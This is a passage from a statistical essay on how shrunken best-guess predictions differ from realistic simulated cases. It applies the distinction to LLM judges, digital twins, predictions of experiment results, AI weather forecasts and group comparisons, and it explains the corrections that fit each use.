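All four corrections in the table brought the average grade within 0.08 points of the reference, but the grade for a typical answer was still off by about a third of a point. Morandi points out that giving every answer the average grade would make the average exactly right but give no information about any individual answer.

Errors can also cancel between groups. Suppose a judge grades long answers one point too high and short answers one point too low, and half of the answers are long. The average grade is right even though every grade is off by a point. A regression on the judge's grade alone can't correct these errors, because a long answer that deserves a 3 and a short answer that deserves a 5 both receive a 4.

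*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) addresses this problem for judges that choose the better of two answers. Its method recalibrates the judge's confidence within groups, such as pairs in which one answer is longer or comes from the judge's own model family. The method can use a numerical summary of the text instead of a list of groups, but only if that summary captures the judge's errors. Naming a group gives a stronger guarantee. On five sets of human preferences, the method reduced miscalibration within groups and made the judge more accurate.

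#### When only the average matters

Developers who want to know what share of a chatbot's answers are correct can estimate it from the judge's verdicts, then adjust the estimate using the judge's sensitivity and specificity, as described earlier. They don't need to fix individual verdicts, but the adjustment can require many human labels.

In the earlier example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 grades a chatbot that is right half the time. If people check a random 200 of the answers and the judge grades an unlimited number, the variance formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues gives a 95% margin of error of 8.9 percentage points. The 200 human verdicts alone would give a margin of 6.9 points, so the developers would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge.

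A method called PPI++ makes better use of the same data:

estimated share = human share in the sample + λ × (judge's share overall − judge's share in the sample)

If the judge approves a smaller share of all the answers than of the sample, the sample was probably a little too easy, and the formula lowers the estimate. With unlimited judge verdicts, the best λ is the efficiency slope from regressing human verdicts on the judge's, which is 0.625 here, and the margin of error falls to 5.5 points. If the judge's verdicts were uninformative, the best λ would be zero and the estimate would depend only on the human labels.

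The correction based on sensitivity and specificity is practical because developers can measure the judge once and reuse the numbers for other chatbots. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose two chatbots are each right half the time, but the second writes more persuasive wrong answers, so the judge's specificity is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The judge approves 60% of the first chatbot's answers and 70% of the second's. Applying the first chatbot's correction to both gives estimated accuracies of 50% and 67%, which widens the false gap from 10 points to 17.

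The widening factor is 1 divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so the risk is greatest with weak judges. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Fiedler found that this denominator was 0.09 for the judge Mistral Large when it graded Gemma 3 and 0.38 when it graded Qwen 2.5. Applying the same correction to both models reversed the sign of their estimated accuracy difference, and the confidence interval excluded the true difference. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before sharing a correction, though this uses some of the human labels that sharing would save.

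## When the task calls for realistic variation

A market researcher may want a thousand simulated customers who disagree with one another as much as real customers do. An engineer designing a flood barrier may want simulated storms that are as severe as real ones. A forecast that stays close to the average doesn't help these users, even if nobody could predict each outcome more accurately.

A *best guess* is the conditional mean, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error. A *simulated case* is a random draw from the outcomes that could occur given the same information. For an event with an 80% chance, the best guess is always 0.8, while a good simulator outputs 1 on 80% of its runs and 0 on the rest.

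Simulated cases should vary as much as real ones. Their link with the actual outcome is weaker than a best guess's, because the simulator adds random variation of its own. If R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the information explains, a perfect simulator has a dispersion ratio of 1, but its correlation with the outcome and its efficiency slope are both only R². Its mean squared error is twice that of the best guess. In the running example:

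| Output | Standard deviation | Correlation with outcome | Efficiency slope | Mean squared error | Share of likely events it says will happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal forecaster | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 | Gives 0.8 to each |
| Perfect simulator | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 80% |
| Extreme forecaster | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 100% |

The perfect simulator forecasts so poorly that it scores worse than saying 0.5 every time, and its slope makes it look badly overconfident. The extreme forecaster has the right overall spread but is a poor simulator, because every likely event happens in its simulations.

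An auditor can test a simulator by running it, say, nine times for each case and ranking the real outcome among the draws. If the real outcome is just like another draw, it will be the highest of the ten values in 10% of cases, with ties broken at random. A simulator that ignores the information it has about each case can pass this test, so the auditor also has to check whether the draws differ between cases that ought to differ.

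A good simulator can also produce the best guess, because averaging many of its draws for the same case gives that guess. Producing realistic variation from a best guess is harder, because the guess contains no information about how far outcomes scatter around it.

Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, argues that a well-calibrated LLM could predict people's average response in each condition of an experiment about as accurately as possible. Yang's theorem concerns squared error, and Yang states that it does not imply that the LLM's responses will have the same distribution as people's. If half of the participants would answer 1 and the rest 5, an LLM that always answered 3 would predict the average perfectly, although no participant would give that answer. The theorem also assumes that the model's training data represent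 the population under study, which is doubtful for text from the internet.

### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is an LLM that imitates a particular person, usually by reading that person's answers to earlier questions. In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) ran 19 studies on people who had already answered more than 500 questions, asking them and their GPT-4.1 twins the same new questions. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. The correlation between twins and people averaged 0.197.

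Peng and colleagues concluded that the twins' answers are overly "shrunk" toward those of the underlying model, and proposed the human standard deviation as a benchmark for progress. That benchmark is sensible for a simulated population but far too high for predicting individuals, because best guesses that correlate at 0.197 with people's actual answers should have a standard deviation only 0.197 times the human one.

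The table shows the efficiency slope (correlation divided by dispersion ratio) at several dispersion ratios, and the squared error after correcting any error in the average. A forecaster who gave everyone the average human answer would have a squared error of 1.

| Dispersion ratio | Efficiency slope | Squared error (human variance = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
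| 0.6 | 0.33 | 1.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.61 |

At ratios above about 0.4, the twins would predict individuals less accurately than guessing the human average for everyone would. If the twins met the proposed benchmark without any new information about people, their squared error would be 61% higher than the error from guessing that average.

Peng and colleagues plot every outcome's ratio in a histogram, and their data are public, so an auditor could divide each outcome's correlation by its ratio. Some verdicts are clear without that calculation. The twins varied at least as much as people on 10 outcomes, and less but not significantly less on another 14. The average study had about 700 participants, so those 24 ratios were probably well above 0.2. Judged as best guesses, the twins' answers on these outcomes were too spread out unless their correlations were unusually high. On the remaining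 140, the twins' standard deviation was significantly smaller, which is compatible with either too much spread or too little.

A good forecaster with little information will be closer to an uninformed forecaster than to the outcomes. Even the optimal forecaster in the running example, who knows quite a lot, is on average 0.30 away from the constant forecaster and 0.32 away from the outcomes. The study gives the same pattern in the twins' answers as another reason for thinking that they are over-shrunk, but the pattern doesn't by itself show this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed on average by 0.175 from those of the same model with no personal information and by 0.252 from the real people's answers.

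These 500 answers seem to hold limited information for predicting how a person will answer new questions. An earlier version of the study, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), compared the twins with XGBoost, an ordinary machine-learning program. For each new question, XGBoost learned from the answers of up to 650 participants and then predicted the others'. The average correlation between its predictions and the actual answers stayed below 0.29, though a better method or more participants might raise it.

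If 0.29 were the highest correlation the information allowed, the best guesses would have a dispersion ratio of 0.29. A perfect simulator would have a ratio of 1 but a correlation of only 0.08, well below that of the existing twins. Developers therefore can't judge one set of answers by both its spread and its correlation with individuals. Making the twins more realistic by sampling answers in proportion to their probability could lower the correlation, which would look like a decline on a leaderboard.

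The effect of temperature, which controls how randomly an LLM picks its words, fits this explanation. The main results used a temperature of 0.7. At zero, which removes most of the random variation between runs, the correlation rose to 0.232. Lowering the temperature therefore helps a company decide which customers to call, but it doesn't suit one that wants the realistic variation of a crowd.

As a simulated crowd, the twins are too alike on 154 of the 164 outcomes, as Peng and colleagues conclude. But a realistic spread is only one requirement. The researchers also generated uniformly random answers, which can be made to vary as much as needed, and these had a correlation of 0.001 with people's answers.

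### A slope that is always negative

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested twins built on several other models, partly with the same 500-question dataset. They regressed each twin's prediction error on the human answer and found negative slopes in all 17 tasks. This looks like strong evidence of compression, meaning that the twins' answers were too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones.

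But the predictor in this regression is the outcome, not the forecast. When the error is the forecast minus the outcome, the slope is the reverse slope minus 1. For a conditional mean, that equals R² − 1, which is negative unless the forecast is perfect. At a correlation of 0.197, perfectly efficient twins would have a slope of −0.96. Stretching their answers to the human standard deviation would move the slope to −0.80, which looks better, but it would make the predictions much worse.

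In a later test on personality questions, the slopes were closest to zero when the twins received the most relevant personal information. Better information should move the slopes toward zero even if the twins were never over-shrunk.

Zhang and Ma also tried two corrections on the personality answers. The first matched the distributions, so that if 10% of people chose the top answer, 10% of twins did too. This consistently lowered the correlation between twins and people, because LLMs often give many twins the same answer and the method has to separate them at random, which adds noise. The second used a regression, fitted on a sample of people, to adjust the twins' answers. When the twins had full personal information, this reduced the errors in their personality scores and brought the relationships between those scores and other measures closer to the human ones.

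As with AI judges, matching the distributions suits a report on the whole group, such as an opinion poll, and the regression suits predictions about individuals.

### Training a model to vary

There is no general reason why an LLM must vary too little. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If people choose equally among five answers, two people's answers will match 20% of the time. A model whose answers match 40% of the time has half as much variety, as if it chose equally among two and a half answers.

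The researchers compared four small open-weight models with respondents to three large social surveys. Three of the models gave matching answers too often, typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human respondents did. After enough further training on real survey answers, all four were close to the human level. The researchers also measured how similar the models' solutions to programming problems were. Some models' solutions were too varied at first, and training on human solutions reduced the variation toward the human level.

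This works because the training uses the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, so the model learns the distribution of answers and not just the average. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap in matching probability is at most the square root of the amount by which the model's average logarithmic score exceeds the lowest possible. The guarantee is loose, since an excess of 0.01 still allows a gap of 0.1.

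A model's answers can vary as much as people's do and still be wrong. If 70% of people say yes to a question and a model says yes 30% of the time, two randomly chosen human answers agree 58% of the time, and so do two of the model's. An auditor also needs to compare the model's answers with the human ones.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers also use LLMs to predict the results of experiments before running them. A *treatment effect* is the difference in average response between people who receive different versions of a question or message. The usual complaint is that LLMs exaggerate these effects rather than compress them. Peng and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones but were systematically too large, and another in which LLMs reproduced about three quarters of the main effects but tended to exaggerate their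 size.

LLMs can understate the differences between people and overstate the differences between conditions. This may be because the researcher writes the treatment into every prompt and the model responds to it in much the same way each time, whereas some real participants overlook it or don't care.

Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation within each condition, which can add to the exaggeration. If a treatment moves people and twins by the same amount but the twins vary half as much, the twins' standardized effect is twice as large. An auditor should therefore compare effects in the original units or divide both by the human standard deviation.

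Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, report standardized effects for twelve classic experiments on judgment, using twins that ran on GPT-4.1-mini. The twins overstated four effects, understated three, reversed four and showed no effect in one. Here are four of them, with the correlation between twins and people in the same condition:

| Experiment | Human effect | Twin effect | Correlation within conditions |
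|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (gains or losses) | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Base rate | 0.85 | 3.85 | 0.033 |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |

In the base-rate experiment, participants estimate the chance that someone is an engineer after learning that the group contains 30 or 70 engineers. Zhang and Ma found that several other LLMs often just repeated the stated rate. This would inflate the standardized effect, because the gap between conditions would be large and answers within each condition would barely vary. In the anchoring task, the models they tested often recalled the correct answer (the number of African countries), so they made no estimate that the misleading number in the question could bias.

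The framing result shows that a model can get an average effect about right without predicting anything about individuals. The proportion-dominance twins got the effect wrong but best predicted who would answer high or low. A researcher who wants to replace some human participants needs this individual information. Wang and colleagues show that even with unlimited predictions, the variance of an estimate can fall by at most the square of the within-condition correlation. A correlation of 0.26 is equivalent to adding about 7% more participants. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028, which is equivalent to adding less than a tenth of one percent.

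#### What a weight of 0.12 means

The PPI++ formula from the discussion of AI judges combines human answers with a model's predictions and gives the predictions a weight λ. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played the participants in three foreign-policy experiments, using survey information about each person. The median estimated λ was 0.11 to 0.12.

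The best weight is roughly the efficiency slope within each condition, and somewhat less when predictions without matching human answers are scarce. A weight near 0.12 therefore suggests that when GPT-4o's answers for two participants differed by one point, the participants' real answers differed by only about 0.12 points on average. The simulated answers varied far too much to be best guesses. But a perfect simulator with an R² of 0.12 would have the same slope, so this is not a flaw in them as simulations of people.

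We can't tell from the weight whether GPT-4o exaggerated the treatment effects, because that depends on comparisons between conditions. The weight also comes from the experiments in which participants decided alone, not the group experiments in the paper's title.

Using the small weight made little difference. With a quarter of the human answers, the average error in the estimated treatment effect was 0.085 with the weighted predictions and 0.086 without any predictions. Giving the predictions full weight raised the error to 0.100. Zhu and colleagues also tried human samples that overrepresented certain kinds of people, where predictions for the missing people might have been more useful. Adding the predictions at full weight reduced the error in only 41% of 120,000 simulated samples and increased it on average.

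The simulations did better at predicting the direction of effects. GPT-4o's agents also deliberated in groups, either as equals or as advisers to a leader, and the effects pointed the same way as in human groups in five of six comparisons. But the researchers found no evidence that the agents could identify who would respond most to a treatment. Agents and people agreed on 91 of 108 combinations of treatment and personal characteristic, but in all 91, neither showed a significant effect.

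The agents sometimes varied more than people did. When hierarchical groups chose between a safe and a risky policy, the variance of members' final choices was 0.178 for the agents and 0.142 for people. In the other two tasks, the agents agreed with one another more than people did.

These results suggest using LLMs to choose which experiments to run, then correcting the predicted effect sizes with a slope learned from earlier experiments. The recent models in Vivalt's study had slopes of 0.86 to 0.90, so their predictions would need only a modest reduction.

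### Smooth weather

Weather modelling involves the same choice between best guesses and simulated cases. Suppose a storm will drop 60 millimetres of rain on one of three towns, and nobody can tell which. The best guess is 20 millimetres for each town. This minimizes the squared error, but it describes moderate rain in all three towns, which cannot happen. Someone who read it as a realistic scenario would wrongly conclude that no town will get more than 50 millimetres.

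Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, its 2023 AI weather model, to minimize squared error. The developers acknowledged that this encourages blurred forecasts when the weather is uncertain. The blurring is strongest in small features such as storms and fronts, and it grows with forecast length because small features become unpredictable first.

A best guess should lose some of the weather's variability. Meteorologists often treat a correlation of 0.6 between forecast and actual departures from normal as the limit of a useful forecast. At that limit, the forecast that minimizes squared error has 60% of the weather's standard deviation and 36% of its variance. A physics-based model normally keeps most of the natural variability, because each run simulates one way the weather could develop. The smoother forecast can therefore have a lower squared error even if both forecasts contain the same amount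 of information about the weather.

#### The dispute over records

*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with the European Centre's physics-based model. The physics-based model had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind. The AI models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken. According to the study, these results suggest that AI models have trouble with weather beyond anything in their training data.

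Shrinkage alone could produce the same pattern, because selecting only the records means grouping cases by outcome, as in the forecaster's dilemma. In the following example, outcomes and forecasts follow bell curves, and the weather has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The AI gives best guesses, while the physics-based model has slightly less information but its forecasts vary realistically.

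| | AI best guess | Physics-based run |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the weather | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Typical error, all days | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Average forecast when the outcome is 3 | 1.92 | 2.25 |
| Typical error when the outcome is 3 | 1.18 | 1.00 |

The AI is more accurate overall but less accurate on extreme days, even though it has no trouble with unfamiliar weather. Its forecasts exceed 3 about one-fifteenth as often as the actual weather does.

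This doesn't show that the AI models can extrapolate. To find out, an auditor could take the days when a model forecast unusually extreme weather and compare the forecasts with what happened. If the model is merely giving best guesses, outcomes will match the forecasts on average. If it cannot go beyond its training data, its forecasts will level off near the old records, and the outcomes will be more extreme than the forecasts.

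The cause matters less to someone who has to issue warnings. A single smooth forecast is a poor basis for deciding whether to prepare for a record, even if it is a perfect best guess, because it leaves out the chance that the record will be broken.

#### Models that generate samples

Newer AI weather models produce an *ensemble*, a set of different forecasts for the same day. Google DeepMind's GenCast (2024) starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a plausible state of the weather, so different noise leads to a different forecast. The European Centre has trained an ensemble model on a version of the CRPS, which penalizes forecasts for being too alike as well as for being far from the outcome.

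In the example with three towns, each member of a good ensemble puts all 60 millimetres on one town, and each town gets the rain in about a third of the members. Users can still get the smooth forecast by averaging the members. They can also count how many members exceed 50 millimetres, or check whether two towns on the same river could flood together, which they couldn't learn from three separate best guesses.

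An auditor should check that each member of an ensemble varies realistically and that only the average of the members shows shrinkage. Ranking the actual outcome among the members' forecasts, as described earlier, shows whether the members differ from one another by the right amount.

### Shrunken predictions used as data

Predictions in a spreadsheet are easy to mistake for measurements. The difference between two groups can then look much too small, as with the satellite estimates of poverty.

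Suppose the north and south have equal populations, and 70% of people in the north support a policy, compared with 30% in the south. An LLM gets one clue about whether each person supports it. The clue is right 80% of the time in both regions, but the LLM isn't given anyone's region. Half of all people support the policy, so the LLM's best estimate of the probability that a person supports it is 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the clue, the same as the optimal forecaster's.

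In the north, 62% of people have a clue that points to support, so the average prediction is 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.2 = 57.2%. In the south it is 42.8%. The predicted gap is therefore 14.4 points, which is the actual gap of 40 points multiplied by the reverse slope of 0.36. Yet the predictions are perfectly calibrated over the whole population.

| Method | North | South | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
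| Real answers | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| Best guesses without the region | 57.2% | 42.8% | 14.4 |
| Random yes/no draws from those guesses | 57.2% | 42.8% | 14.4 |
| Guesses stretched to the real standard deviation | 62% | 38% | 24 |
| Best guesses with the region | 70% | 30% | 40 |

Random draws make individual answers look real but leave the gap unchanged. Stretching the predictions to a realistic spread recovers only part of it. Both fall short because the predictions lack information about the groups, which adjusting the overall spread cannot supply.

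The simplest correction is to give the LLM the region. A best guess that uses the region correctly has the right average in each region, by the law of iterated expectations. But LLMs may use such information badly. In one of the studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins exaggerated liberals' support for regulating prices. Analysts who use twins may therefore understate differences between groups when the model lacks information about group membership, and overstate them when it has that information.

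If people's real answers are available from an earlier survey, the analyst can estimate the reverse slope and divide the gap by it, which gives 14.4 / 0.36 = 40. This works only if the clue is equally reliable in both regions and in the earlier survey. Developers run the same risk when they apply one AI judge's correction to several chatbots. Wang and colleagues similarly warn about carrying a correction from one population to another, because nobody can check it without human answers from the new population.

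The safest correction is to apply the PPI++ formula to new human answers from a random sample in each region. With 100 human answers and predictions for everyone, the standard error of the corrected estimate is 3.8 points, compared with 4.6 for the human answers alone. The predictions help here because the clue is informative. If they correlated with human answers only as well as most digital twins do, they would barely reduce the standard error.

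Too little variation can also lead researchers to plan studies that are too small. They use the standard deviation to decide how many participants an experiment needs, and that number is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. If a researcher plans a study using twins whose answers have half the standard deviation of people's, the study will have a quarter of the participants it needs, even if the twins predict the treatment effect exactly.

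Relationships between answers can also be too strong. When a model derives a twin's answers to two questions from the same few facts, the answers lack the unrelated quirks that weaken the relationship in real people. Zhang and Ma found that answers to personality questions were often more strongly tied to the underlying traits in twins than in people. A psychologist who developed a questionnaire by testing it on twins might therefore think it more reliable than it is.
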